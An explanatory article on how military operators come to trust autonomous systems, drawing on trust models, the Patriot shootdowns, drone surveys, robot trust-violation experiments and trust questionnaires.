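# Trust in military autonomous systems: ability, integrity and benevolence, and how operators' trust changes

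## What it means to trust a military machine

Military autonomous systems are machines that choose and carry out actions toward a set goal without step-by-step human commands. They include uncrewed aircraft, ground robots and the automatic systems that pull a fighter jet out of a dive. The operator is the person who directs the machine, supervises it or works beside it during a mission. Armed forces study operators' trust because it affects whether people use these machines and how closely they watch them. Operators may switch off a good machine if they trust it too little, or let a poor one kill the wrong people if they trust it too much. The aim is for operators to trust a machine as much as it warrants, which sometimes means trusting it less than they already do.

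### Autonomy and teaming

An uncrewed aircraft that flies with a piloted fighter is a useful example. *Trusted Partners* (Konaev, Huang and Chahal, 2021) describes the US Air Force's Skyborg programme, which planned cheap autonomous drones as partners for fighter jets. A fighter carries its sensors, weapons and pilot in one airframe, so the pilot has to go wherever the sensors need to be. A drone can carry sensors ahead of the fighter, and the Air Force can accept losing the drone. Aircraft of this kind have since reached flight tests.

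A drone that holds the height and heading its pilot enters is automated, because it follows a fixed procedure to do work that a person would otherwise do. A drone is autonomous if the pilot tells it to search a valley for enemy radars and it picks its own route and works out what to do when cloud hides the valley floor. Writers draw the line in different places. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, reserves the word "autonomy" for machines that run without human guidance and without any chance for a human to intervene. By that standard, a drone that the pilot can call back is only under "supervisory control", in which a person sets goals, monitors and steps in when necessary. The looser sense suits questions of trust better, since an operator who can still step in has to keep deciding whether to.

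The pilot and drone are an example of human-machine teaming, in which people and autonomous systems share a task and each depends on what the other does. The drone reports on the valley to the pilot, who sets the goal and calls off the search when the mission changes.

### Trust and the words around it

*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (1995), a management paper by Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman, gives a widely used definition of trust. A person trusts another party when they are willing to be vulnerable to its actions because they expect it to do something that matters to them, whether or not they can monitor or control it. In this model, people judge whether a party deserves trust by its ability (skill at the task), integrity (holding to principles they accept) and benevolence (giving weight to their interests).

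Vulnerability is central to trust. A pilot who enters the valley because the drone reported no radars is trusting the drone in this sense, and will be in danger if the report is wrong.

People often use "trust" to mean several related things. Trustworthiness is how much trust the drone deserves for a given task in given conditions, so the same drone may deserve a lot over open desert and little over forest. Perceived trustworthiness is the pilot's judgement of the drone's ability, integrity and benevolence, and that judgement can be wrong. Reliance is what the pilot actually does, which may not match how much the pilot trusts the drone. A pilot with no other source of information may act on the drone's report while doubting it, and a pilot who trusts the drone may still check the valley in person because there is time.

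Researchers use the word "trust" in different senses, so two studies of trust may have measured different things. Konaev and colleagues, for example, define it as confidence in a system's reliability and its ability to do its task, which is closer to perceived trustworthiness than to a willingness to be vulnerable.

Assurance concerns people further from the machine, such as a commander deciding whether to send the drones out. In *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Assurance of AI and Autonomy*, Tate (2021) calls a system assured when the relevant authorities have enough justified confidence in its trustworthiness to authorise its use in specified contexts. The paper comes from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit research body that works for the US government. How much confidence is enough depends on the risks and benefits. The pilot needs a sense of when to rely on the drone and when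 to doubt it, which comes from displays, training and familiarity as well as from test results. Tate compares the field's present state to early civil engineering, when building a bridge was often easier than knowing how much weight it could bear.

### Tate's three conditions

Tate also gives a working definition of trustworthiness itself. A system is trustworthy to the extent that it meets three conditions:

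1. When people employ it correctly, it dependably does well what they intend it to do.
2. When people employ it correctly, it dependably avoids doing undesirable things.
3. The people who are to work with it will dependably employ it correctly.

Under the first two conditions alone, a manufacturer could blame almost any accident on misuse. The third removes that defence, because if ordinary crews with the training they really get tend to misuse a system, the system is to that extent untrustworthy, however well its hardware and software run. Testing the machine alone therefore cannot establish trustworthiness. Engineers who know the drone's every quirk learn little about the third condition by flying it themselves.

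Tate's example is a self-driving car that sometimes needs its driver to take sudden, decisive action after hours of boredom. People are very bad at this, so the car cannot be trustworthy, however well it drives the rest of the time. He also cites AI aids for reading medical images. They helped doctors find cancers in controlled experiments, but in clinics they raised costs without improving detection, and some patients did worse. One explanation is that people behave differently when they know they are in an experiment, which is a reason to be cautious about military trials that put hand-picked crews under observation. Operators' trust also changes as they gain experience, so a system can meet the third condition during testing and fail it a year later. This is partly why Tate rejects the idea that designers can "build in" trust.

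The condition assumes that somebody knows what correct employment is. In the case that follows, the crews acted as they had been trained to, but their training was wrong.

### Too much trust: the Patriot shootdowns

Calibration is the match between an operator's trust and the machine's trustworthiness. Overtrust is trusting the machine more than its trustworthiness warrants, and undertrust is trusting it less. Since trustworthiness varies with the task, the same level of trust can be right for one target and badly wrong for the next. The US Army's Patriot air defence system showed this when it shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

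Patriot has two operating modes. In semi-automatic mode, it cannot fire until an operator authorises the shot. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who had worked with the system since the late 1970s, traces the logic of the automatic mode to Safeguard, an earlier system that the Army designed to intercept the first salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower, in crowded airspace where it is far easier to mistake one object for another. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it told units in its guidance not to use automatic mode.

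That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when crews switched Patriot to automatic mode against Iraqi Scuds because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a person to control each step of an interception. The Army was delighted with Patriot after the war, despite anecdotal reports of close calls with friendly aircraft. It then assigned less experienced crews to the system and gave them less training.

In 2003 a Patriot system misclassified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The crew fired, which the rules allowed as self-defence. Commanders then wanted a second check before any shot, so units put their launchers on standby, but they left the system in automatic mode. On 2 April, electromagnetic interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", intending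 only to prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first launcher to become ready fired. With no ballistic missile to find, the interceptor's seeker locked on to a US Navy F/A-18, and the pilot died.

An Army board of inquiry recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because it found there had been enough evidence to abort the missile in flight. Hawley thought this was unfair and reflected hindsight bias, since the crews had acted as their training and commanders had taught them, on a widespread but mistaken belief that the system was reliable. His laboratory, in a later assessment requested by the general in charge of Army air defence at Fort Bliss, held the Army as an institution mainly responsible. The Army had trusted the system naively. It had not prepared crews to oversee automated operations or recognised that supervising a machine is a different kind of task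 from controlling one by hand. Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated.

Hawley has a stake in this account, because he had warned the Army about automatic mode in an unpublished 1992 paper and the shootdowns proved him right. But the board also faulted the Army for training crews by rote, and one of the board's lead technical specialists told him that his paper had predicted everything. The Army has since accepted that the system is sometimes wrong and now trains crews to question what Patriot reports. In 2017, however, Hawley was still seeing the same kinds of error in operational tests, mostly when something unexpected happened.

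Overtrust may also have contributed to a far deadlier error. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, American missiles hit a school in Minab and killed at least 123 children. Officials named over-reliance on AI as one of several causes, along with outdated imagery and staffing cuts, according to a Bloomberg investigation relayed in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026). Palantir, which makes the Maven targeting software, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (*Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, Outlook India, September 2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November (*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, Newsweek, November 2026). Maven supported human decisions in choosing targets, so the question at Minab is how much people relied on a machine's advice. The retired general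 David Petraeus believes that a human made the final decision (*Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*, EconoTimes, 2026).

### Too little trust: air support under fire

A correction for overtrust can go too far. After the second Patriot shootdown, the Air Force, which controls Patriot's engagements, barred the batteries from firing without its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. This was prudent for aircraft, but ballistic missiles often leave no time to request authorisation. By Hawley's account, the rule therefore put Patriot out of action, and it was luck that no more missiles came. He sees a similar danger in a mass missile attack, where operators who refuse to give the system any autonomy could be overwhelmed.

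Ground troops' attitudes to drones are the more disputed example. From 2014 to early 2015, the political scientists Julia Macdonald and Jacquelyn Schneider surveyed about 450 US joint terminal attack controllers, who direct air strikes from the ground, and joint fires observers, who help them with targeting. Almost 90 percent preferred a crewed aircraft in hypothetical situations where the enemy was near and the risk of friendly fire was high. In interviews, controllers said they would rather have one piloted A-10 attack aircraft than ten drones.

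In *Trust, Confidence, and the Future of Warfare*, Macdonald and Schneider (2018) distinguish confidence, the belief that a drone can do the job, from trust, the willingness to use it. They could not find the point at which confidence turns into trust. Experience made less difference than they expected. On average, drones made up only 20 percent of the aircraft that respondents had controlled. Those with a larger share liked drones slightly more, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.308). Controllers who had more contact with drone pilots also leaned toward drones, but not significantly.

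Nine officers and specialists, most of them drone pilots, objected strongly in *Trust, Troops, and Reapers* (Anderson, Blair and colleagues, 2018). They pointed to what controllers did in combat. In the fighting for Sirte, in Libya, more than 70 percent of Reaper drone strikes were "danger close", meaning near enough to friendly forces to put them at significant risk, and some landed within 25 metres of them. The group also criticised Macdonald and Schneider's use of snowball sampling, in which respondents suggest other respondents, because it tends to collect people who think alike. The observers in the sample were not qualified to control air strikes. A Reaper also has a human pilot at the other end of a radio link, so a controller's doubts about it may be doubts about a distant person.

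That last objection limits what the survey can show about autonomous systems, whichever side is right about Reapers. The combat figures are less decisive than the pilots suggest. They show that controllers relied on the drones, but controllers under fire may use whatever aircraft is overhead, whether or not they trust it. The pilots were also defending their own aircraft, but they have a good case that the survey was done early, before the campaign against Islamic State gave many controllers their first close experience of armed drones. CNAS's *Why Drones Are Still the Future of War* (2018), from a Washington think tank, accepts that the survey exposed real limitations in the drones of the time, but rejects its authors' advice to reconsider the commitment to uncrewed aircraft.

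The controllers' preference counts as undertrust only if the drones deserved more trust than they got, and Macdonald and Schneider say they did not study whether the controllers' perceptions were accurate. If the controllers were wrong, the consequences could be serious. Crewed aircraft typically carry larger bombs, whose blast can reach friendly troops when the enemy is 30 metres away, and using them also puts a pilot at risk. Askonas and Howard (2018), in *Fuzzy Thinking about Drones*, come closest to testing the controllers' judgement. Howard had directed both kinds of aircraft in Iraq. He and Askonas count one documented case of a drone hitting US troops in Iraq and Afghanistan, against dozens for crewed aircraft. They concede that the comparison is inexact, because there were many more crewed aircraft. Comparing the rates per strike in similar conditions would come much closer to settling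 the question.

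## Judging a machine's ability, integrity and benevolence

Strike records would show how often drones hit friendly troops, which is mainly a question of ability. A controller 30 metres from the enemy may also wonder whether the drone's crew will wait for the controller's clearance to fire, and whether they will leave early because another unit wants the aircraft. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman would call waiting for clearance a matter of integrity and staying overhead a matter of benevolence. But they were writing about people in organisations, and researchers disagree about whether those words can describe a machine.

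### From judgement to action

Imagine an uncrewed resupply vehicle leading a squad on foot along a track that may hold mines. The soldiers walk in its wheel marks, so they are vulnerable to its choice of route and to anything its sensors miss. In the model of Mayer and colleagues, the squad leader gets from first meeting the vehicle to following it in five steps:

1. The leader brings a propensity to trust, which is a general readiness to trust that exists before any experience of this vehicle.
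2. From briefings, training and other units' stories, the leader judges the vehicle's ability, integrity and benevolence.
3. These judgements, together with propensity, produce some degree of trust, meaning willingness to walk behind the vehicle.
4. The leader weighs that trust against the risk of the situation and acts. A little trust may be enough on a track that another unit used yesterday. After a mine strike nearby, the leader may need much more.
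5. The outcome revises the judgements in step 2.

Changing what soldiers do requires knowing which of these steps is holding them back. Better test data may improve a leader's opinion of the vehicle, but it will not change the decision of a leader who already thinks well of it and considers tonight's track too dangerous for anyone.

The fifth step can also mislead. A safe arrival may raise the leader's opinion of the vehicle even if the track held no mines for it to detect. A leader who never follows the vehicle has no outcomes to learn from.

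### Performance, process and purpose

John Lee and Katrina See adapted the three judgements to machines in *Trust in Automation* (2004). *Automation Biases in Human-Robot Trust Interactions* (Alarcon, 2021), a US Air Force Research Laboratory report, summarises their version. Ability becomes performance, which is what the machine does and how well. Integrity becomes process, which is how the machine does its task. Benevolence becomes purpose, which is why people developed the machine.

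Performance and ability match closely, but the other two pairs match less closely. Automation researchers often treat process as consistency, but a machine can consistently follow a rule that its operators reject. If the resupply vehicle never stops for an injured soldier, its process is predictable, but the squad will still think it lacks integrity. Conversely, a vehicle that learns may change how it searches for mines from month to month while following every rule that its operators care about.

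Purpose differs from benevolence because it is the intention of the people who commissioned the machine, who usually had operators in general in mind. An army may buy resupply vehicles to keep soldiers from getting hurt on supply runs. That purpose is kind, but on a particular night the vehicle's route planner may still choose a route that keeps it on schedule at the expense of the safety of the squad behind it.

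| Judgement | What it means for a person | Closest idea for a machine | Evidence about the resupply vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | Skill at the task | Performance | Share of buried mines it detects in each kind of soil; false alarms per kilometre |
| Integrity | Keeping to principles that others accept | Process | How often its logs show it keeping to announced rules, and when it breaks them |
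| Benevolence | Giving weight to others' interests | Purpose | How much delay its planner accepts to make the soldiers safer |

### The resupply vehicle's record

Ability is the easiest of the three to test. Suppose testers bury 200 practice mines in dry sand and the vehicle finds 190, or 95 percent. In wet clay it finds 120 out of 200, or 60 percent. If a track crosses three mines and detections are independent, the vehicle has an 86 percent chance of finding all three in sand and a 22 percent chance in clay. Squads given only the average detection rate would underestimate the vehicle in sand and overestimate it in clay. False alarms also matter, because each one halts the soldiers in the open.

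To judge the vehicle's integrity, the squad first needs to know what rules it is meant to follow. Suppose the unit's instructions say that it halts before every culvert, signals before it leaves the planned route, and never moves off with a soldier standing close by. Engineers can compare its logs with these rules. If it halted at 98 culverts out of 100, they would need to find out why it missed the other two. Random sensor faults would be a problem of ability. But if the vehicle was running late both times, that would suggest it breaks the rule when short of time, and it may therefore halt at fewer than 98 percent of culverts when the squad is in a hurry.

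Benevolence is harder to observe, because it lies in how the planner trades one good thing for another. Suppose the planner picks the route with the lowest cost *C*, where

*C* = *T* + *wR*.

Here *T* is the travel time in minutes, *R* is the chance, in percentage points, that a soldier gets hurt, and the weight *w* is the number of minutes of delay that the planner treats as equal to one percentage point of risk. A valley road takes 40 minutes with a 2 percent risk, for a total of 40 + 2*w*. A ridge road takes 70 minutes with a 0.5 percent risk, for a total of 70 + 0.5*w*. The totals are equal when *w* is 20, so the vehicle leads the squad through the valley if *w* is lower and along the ridge if it is higher.

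A squad could follow this vehicle for months without learning the value of *w*, because every positive value gives the same route whenever the faster road is also the safer one. Journeys are informative only when speed and safety conflict, so testers have to stage such conflicts.

A high weight can also be wrong. If the vehicle is carrying blood to a field hospital, a patient there may die because of a half-hour delay, and the squad might choose the valley themselves. The squad needs the vehicle to use a weight they would accept for this mission, and they need to know what that weight is.

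Soldiers on the ground can easily confuse these three kinds of evidence. If a mine goes off under the squad, the sensor may have missed it, the vehicle may have skipped a halt, or the planner may have accepted the risk to save time. A planner that badly underestimates *R* will send soldiers down the same dangerous roads as a planner with a low *w*. Soldiers may then blame bad priorities for a failure of ability.

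### Can a machine have good intentions?

The formula also shows why some people object to the word "benevolence". An engineer set the weight *w*, and the vehicle feels nothing for the squad. If *w* is too low, the soldiers' complaint is against the engineer, or the commander who approved the setting.

Wacquez, Zibetti and colleagues (2025), in *What Can Robots Teach Us About Trust and Reliance?*, develop this objection from sociology and philosophy. They use the philosopher Annette Baier's distinction between disappointment, when somebody fails to meet an expectation, and betrayal, which involves self-interest and an intention to harm. A robot can disappoint people by malfunctioning, but it cannot betray them. Trust between people is also mutual and lets each side make claims on the other, whereas it would be odd to demand that a robot treat us as we deserve.

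Wacquez and colleagues also quote the philosopher Lars Hertzberg, who separates trusting a person from relying on one. People who trust someone give up the position of judging that person's conduct, which they would keep if they only relied on them. Hertzberg uses "reliance" to mean an attitude, not simply what an operator does. Wacquez and colleagues find that dealings with robots meet none of these conditions, and they think a sociologist could fairly conclude that robotics researchers have been studying something other than trust.

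Other writers move the moral part of trust from the machine to the people around it. RUSI, a British defence think tank, defines trust in AI as expectations about its behaviour "without reference to intentionality or morality" in the machine. It adds that commanders and operators must trust the purpose for which people use the AI. *Adaptable robots, ethics, and trust* reports interviews in which people were asked to imagine robots storing jackets in a theatre cloakroom. One participant said the issue was "my trust of the theatre to provide good customer service", not trust of the robots.

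The philosophical objection applies to a richer idea of trust than Mayer and colleagues' definition, which does not require the vehicle to trust the soldiers back. Hertzberg's version would also be a bad goal for an army. He holds that someone who trusts a person cannot distrust that person in certain respects, but a well-calibrated squad should trust the vehicle in sand and doubt it in clay. After the Patriot shootdowns, the Army began training crews to question what the system reported, which means training them to keep judging it. Wacquez and colleagues themselves keep the idea of trust in robots, but propose treating it as a practical way of dealing with a situation. They note that people often hold robots to social expectations and react badly when robots break them.

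Those on the other side of the dispute argue mainly that operators judge a machine's priorities whatever philosophers say about its intentions. Alarcon cites earlier research on the automatic system that takes control of a fighter about to hit the ground. Pilots' trust in the system depended significantly on how benevolent they thought it was.

Cadets made similar judgements of a robot adviser in *Robots in the moral loop*, a field experiment by Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025). For three months, 62 US military cadets on a strategy course did simulated command-and-control tasks with an adviser, which was a humanoid robot for 41 of them and a person for the other 21. The cadets then faced a hypothetical choice between soldiers' lives and civilians' lives. The adviser recommended minimising total deaths, which meant sacrificing the civilians. About half of each group changed their answers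 (20 of the 41 with a robot and 10 of the 21 with a person). The experiment had no group without advice, so some of these changes may simply reflect second thoughts.

However, the two groups of cadets explained themselves differently. Several of those with the robot doubted that it understood morality at all, and one wrote, "He only sees the end goal." None of those with a human adviser questioned the adviser's basic capacity for moral reasoning, although one called the adviser an idiot. Cadets who thought much less of the robot's morals still seem to have given its advice about as much weight as others gave a person's.

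### Why autonomy makes priorities matter

Roff and Danks (2018) argue in *Trust but Verify* that an autonomous weapon, unlike a rifle, has priorities for a soldier to worry about. Their argument starts from what soldiers need in battle. The slides of their talk on the same subject, *How to (Not) Trust an Autonomous Weapons System*, distinguish two kinds of trust. Thin trust rests on knowing what something will do in familiar conditions, and it is all soldiers need to have in a rifle or a truck. Thick trust rests on knowing why someone acts, which lets soldiers anticipate one another in situations nobody trained for.

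Roff and Danks consider weapons that select and engage targets without an operator, notice when the context has changed, and plan beyond the immediate goal. Such a weapon may do something new even in a familiar place, so soldiers cannot predict it well enough for thin trust. It also lacks human beliefs and desires, so they have little to base thick trust on. Roff and Danks conclude that more autonomy leads to less trust, at least for weapons of the near future.

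Their remedy is for soldiers to understand the weapon's "values, beliefs, and dispositions", for example by training with it as a full unit or through a specialist handler like those who work with military animals. This is in tension with the warning in the slides that human ideas of belief and desire may not fit such machines, especially those that learn. But soldiers can know a machine's dispositions without assuming it has an inner life. If the squad knows roughly what *w* is, they can predict which road the vehicle will take in a valley that neither they nor its designers have ever seen, which would be much harder if they knew only that the designers meant well.

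In *The role of benevolence in trust of autonomous systems*, Atkinson (2015) tried to turn benevolence into something engineers could build and measure. The US Air Force funded the project at the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition from 2012 to 2015. Atkinson treats the belief that someone is benevolent as a structure of smaller beliefs. A person must believe that the other party wishes them well, has no hidden motive, is disposed to act in their favour and will remain so, and is competent enough for its goodwill to be useful. Without these beliefs, people may see the other party as merely helpful. They see benevolence more readily in someone whose attitudes resemble their own, or who acts against self-interest.

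Parts of this structure fit the resupply vehicle badly. Soldiers may admire it for driving first down a dangerous track, but it has no interests to sacrifice. The disposition to act in someone's favour fits much better. Atkinson says this disposition requires a mechanism for choosing and choices that lean towards certain outcomes. A route planner that gives weight to safety has both.

Such dispositions are hard to measure. Atkinson linked some of the component beliefs to internal states of autonomous systems, but found it too difficult to finish devising ways to measure those states. The equation for the resupply vehicle is easier to inspect than many real systems, because a planner that has learned from data may contain no single number corresponding to *w*. Testers would then have to infer its priorities from the choices it makes.

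Atkinson's team also surveyed experts and decision-makers in autonomy. Respondents rated the importance of 28 qualities in a machine, then decided in six scenarios whether to give a task to a person, an autonomous system or some other agent. They rated achieving the desired result and avoiding harm as highly important. But their ratings did not predict their decisions, which varied with the scenario, with personality and with tolerance for particular kinds of risk. So it may not be enough to ask operators whether benevolence matters to them.

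The 28 qualities covered competence, predictability, openness and safety. The team studied benevolence in a separate experiment, which placed people in a simulated warehouse disaster to see whether they would cooperate more readily with a rescue robot if they thought it was benevolent. The grant ended before the team finished the trials.

The sceptics are right that responsibility lies with people, since someone set the vehicle's priorities or failed to check what it had learned, and it makes no sense to reprimand a route planner. But to predict what the planner will do, the squad still needs to know its priorities as well as its detection rate. The people behind the vehicle are also worth judging, if only because they can change *w* overnight with a software update.

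### A game with one fault at a time

Soldiers rarely know which failing caused a mine strike, so mine strikes are poor experiments. *Trust Violations in Human-Human and Human-Robot Interactions* (Alarcon, Hamdan and colleagues, 2022) used a money game in which the loss stayed the same and only the reason for it changed. The team recruited participants from a local university and through Craigslist advertisements, and the 44 who completed the game were 18 to 62 years old.

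Each participant played a banker with $50 of real money. The partner, called the runner, was either a person in another room or a NAO, a small humanoid robot on a nearby desk. In each of five rounds, the runner promised a return and the banker lent between $1 and $13. The runner then had two minutes to collect boxes in a virtual maze before sending money back. The researchers had in fact recorded all the runs in advance.

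In rounds three and four the runner committed a trust violation, an event in which a partner falls short of what someone expected. Each banker saw only one kind:

- For an ability violation, the runner bumped into buildings and wandered into areas with no boxes.
- For an integrity violation, the runner collected boxes as well as before but sent back less than it had promised, with no explanation.
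- For a benevolence violation, the runner mostly collected red boxes, which earned money for the runner alone.

Bankers got the same amount back in all three cases, so the size of the loss could not explain any difference between the cases. After each round, the bankers rated the runner's ability, benevolence and integrity on a 17-item questionnaire.

Ability violations reduced perceived ability more than the other two violations did. Perceived benevolence, perceived integrity and the sums that people lent each fell by a similar amount whichever violation occurred. The ratings rose again when the runner behaved well in round five, though not to their earlier level. Bankers rated robots and humans much alike, although the team had expected them to hold a robot's clumsiness against it more than a person's, because many people assume that automation is nearly perfect. Partner type made a significant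 difference only to lending. After the violations, people lent more money to the robot than to the human, the opposite of what the team had expected.

The experiment was too small to show that people judge robots as they judge each other, even though its results look like evidence of this. The degrees of freedom in the analysis imply that it covered 42 people, or about seven in each of the six groups formed by three violations and two kinds of partner.

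The team had to compare seven people with seven others to test whether clumsiness damages a robot's perceived ability more than a person's. With groups this small, the gap between two averages has to exceed roughly one standard deviation (a measure of how much individuals typically differ from one another) to be statistically significant. If the true gap were half a standard deviation, which psychologists usually call a medium effect, the experiment would detect it only about one time in seven. Pooling the groups to compare all 21 people who had a robot with all 21 who had a human helps, but it would still miss a medium effect more often than not.

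The lending result is no firmer. The analysis included 16 tests of whether partner type mattered, alone or in combination with round and violation. At the usual 5 percent threshold, chance alone would produce about one significant result in 16 tests, and the team found one. Alarcon and colleagues call their sample underpowered and urge caution. They also point out that the robot sat beside the participant, moving and talking, while the human was out of sight. Some participants may also have wondered why a robot would want money.

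### Larger samples and mixed results

Alarcon's 2021 report covers the wider programme, with 204 people in laboratory studies and 953 online. In the laboratory, robots lost more of their overall perceived trustworthiness than humans did after ability and benevolence violations, but there was no difference after integrity violations. Alarcon suggests that people knew too little about why the money was missing for their preconceptions about machines to affect their judgement. When the programme ran the same violations online, the human partner lost more overall. Because the result reversed between settings, it is risky to use either one to predict how soldiers beside a vehicle would react.

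In a later paper from the group, *Differential biases in human-human versus human-robot interactions*, Alarcon, Capiola and colleagues (2023) found that people judged human and robot partners differently on ability, integrity and benevolence, but found no difference in what people did with their money. Tossell's cadets similarly doubted the robot's morals but took its advice about as often as a person's. If this pattern holds more widely, researchers who record only behaviour will miss changes in what operators think of a machine.

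Emotional reactions to humans and robots differ more clearly. *Affective Responses to Trust Violations in a Human-Autonomy Teaming Context* (Alarcon, Lyons and colleagues, 2024) compared how people felt after each kind of violation. Positive feelings fell further when a robot was incompetent than when a person was, but further when a person broke a promise or acted selfishly than when a robot did. People also felt more negative overall with a human partner. This roughly fits Baier's distinction if people see selfishness in a human as betrayal and in a robot as something less. The 2022 experiment gave weak evidence of a related pattern. Bankers judged a human who broke a promise to have less integrity than a robot that did so, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.07 for the combined test of all three judgements).

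The 2024 result gives some support to sceptics about machine benevolence, since people do seem to react more mildly to a robot's selfishness. But it does not show that they ignore it, and in the 2021 laboratory study, a robot that collected boxes only for itself lost more perceived trustworthiness than a person who did the same. People may feel less hurt by a selfish machine and still conclude that they should not depend on it.

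The most consistent result across these studies is that failures of ability stand out. The group also had trouble separating integrity from benevolence, even in an online study where every partner was supposedly human. Alarcon groups both as "will do" judgements, while ability is a "can do" judgement. Soldiers might likewise see little difference between a vehicle that skips a halt and one whose planner gives too much weight to saving time. Engineers would still need to tell them apart, because they would fix the first by enforcing a rule and the second by changing a weight.

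All of these studies come from one research group using one game, and some may share participants, so they do not confirm each other as independent experiments would. The game may also exaggerate the importance of ability because collecting boxes is a test of performance, a limitation noted in the 2022 paper. Players could lose only money, and soldiers may respond differently to harm from a machine's error and harm from its choice when the harm is an injury.

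### Robots that come with good intentions

Experiments with security robots come closer to a military setting. Lyons, Vo and colleagues (2021), in *Trusting Autonomous Security Robots*, showed 320 people a video of a robot guarding an entrance. It checked visitors' credentials, let in those it could verify and sent the others back to a checkpoint. It also used a nonlethal weapon on one of three visitors, who was working with the researchers. The team varied the robot's reliability and what people learned about its social intent, making eight versions.

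Reliability affected both trust and perceived trustworthiness. Stated intent affected perceived trustworthiness, but no such effect was reported on willingness to be vulnerable to the robot. In Mayer and colleagues' terms, stated intent changed the judgements in step 2 but did not clearly change the trust in step 3.

In *The Role of Decision Authority and Stated Social Intent*, Lyons, Jessup and Vo (2024) described a security robot to 340 online volunteers as having either benevolent or self-protective intent. They also varied its decision authority, meaning how far it could act on its own. People trusted the benevolent robot more, and intent seemed to matter most when the robot could decide for itself whether to act on it. This supports Roff and Danks's view that autonomy makes a machine's priorities more important to the people around it. If a robot must wait for a guard's order before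 it uses force, the guard's intentions may matter more than any attributed to the robot.

In both studies, people were more willing to accept such a robot in military use than in public places. However, they judged it from a video or a description, without encountering it in person. A soldier who worked beside the robot would have more to lose from misjudging it, and more chances to discover the mistake.

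People in these experiments were also told the robot's intent and could not check whether its choices matched it. The results therefore show that a description can raise perceived benevolence, which is useful if the description is true but produces overtrust if it is false. A manufacturer could tell the squad that its resupply vehicle puts soldiers first but leave *w* at 5, and the squad would find out only on a night when the fast road was the dangerous one. An experiment could test for this by varying a robot's real priorities separately from its description and measuring how long people take to notice the difference.

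## Measuring an operator's trust

To learn how long people take to notice a robot's real priorities, an experimenter has to detect when their trust in it changes. Researchers either ask people how much they trust the robot or watch what they do. Neither method shows whether the trust is deserved, because that also depends on the machine.

### Asking the operator

Jian, Bisantz and Drury published the most widely used questionnaire in 2000. It has 12 statements, which people rate from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Five express distrust, such as "The system is deceptive", and the rest are meant to express trust, such as "I am confident in the system". Jian and colleagues treated distrust as the opposite of trust, so researchers usually reverse the five distrust ratings and combine all 12 into one score.

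That score can mislead. In *Re-examining the Trust in Autonomy (TIA) Scale as Trust and Distrust Factors*, Wright, Fiore and colleagues (2024) pooled 503 completed forms from 91 people in six US Army Research Laboratory experiments. The answers fell into two related groups, trust and distrust. In one of the experiments, with 20 people, trust ratings followed how reliable people thought the machine was, but distrust ratings mostly did not. An operator may therefore think a drone is dependable and still be wary of it, which the combined score would show as moderate trust. The twelfth statement, "I am familiar with the system", fits poorly with the others, and it raises the trust score of a crew that knows a machine's faults well.

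Scores on the questionnaire do differ between good and bad systems. In *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025) gave it to 540 American online volunteers in 2023, after each had read a short story about an AI application such as a self-driving car. Scores were higher when the application performed well or acted with integrity, and they strongly predicted whether people said they would follow its advice. The team also made a version short enough to use during a mission. Its three items cover only whether people are confident in the system, find it reliable and can trust it. Scores on this version also fell when an assistant lacked integrity, but no item mentions integrity, so a low score cannot show what the operator objects to.

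People answer Kristin Schaefer's questionnaire (2016) in percentages, for example to "What % of the time will this robot be dependable?" Testers can compare some of these answers directly with the machine's record, which they cannot do with a rating of 5 out of 7. The full version has 40 items and the short one has 14, although the *Trust Perception Scale-HRI* (2024) entry in George Mason University's HRI Scale Database identifies only 11 of the 14. Two of those 11 cover whether the robot will "follow directions" and "perform exactly as instructed", which suits a remote-controlled robot better than one that picks its own route. The full version also covers whether the robot protects people and can tell friend from foe, but none of the 11 items does. *Trust in Autonomous Human--Robot Collaboration* (2026) found that people answered Schaefer's items consistently, but warned that a questionnaire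 completed afterwards may miss moment-to-moment changes.

Mayer and Davis wrote a questionnaire in 1999 that scores ability, integrity and benevolence separately. Its items are about senior managers ("Top management is very concerned about my welfare"), so researchers have to reword them to refer to the machine. After a mine strike, separate scores would help show whether soldiers blame an autonomous vehicle's sensor or its priorities. The scores don't measure whether soldiers are willing to walk behind the vehicle, so testers need to ask about that as well.

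The benevolence items are also awkward to answer about a machine. *Mortal vs. Machine*, a proposal for comparing trust in people and robots, leaves benevolence out, partly because many respondents drop out when given existing benevolence items. It asks instead about "value congruence", meaning whether the robot weighs competing aims as the person would. For the resupply vehicle, the question would be whether the squad accepts the weight *w* that its planner gives to their safety, which soldiers can answer without deciding whether a vehicle can wish them well.

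Malle and Ullman's (2021) questionnaire measures performance trust and moral trust separately. People judge how well 16 descriptions fit the machine. Eight concern performance, such as "competent", and eight concern morality, such as "has integrity". Their definition of trust mentions benevolence, but none of the descriptions is directly about goodwill. The questionnaire would have suited Tossell's experiment with cadets and a robot adviser. The HRI Scale Database's *Multidimensional Measure of Trust (MDMT)* (2024) recommends using a later version.

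A single question may be enough to detect that trust has changed. *Sensitivity of Trust Scales in the Face of Errors*, a 2022 study set in a COVID-19 triage scenario, found that one question was as sensitive to changes in trust as two established questionnaires, including Malle and Ullman's. Finding out why trust changed takes more questions. Razin and Alexander (2024), in *Developing AI Trust*, advise defence testers to use short surveys during a task and longer ones before and after it.

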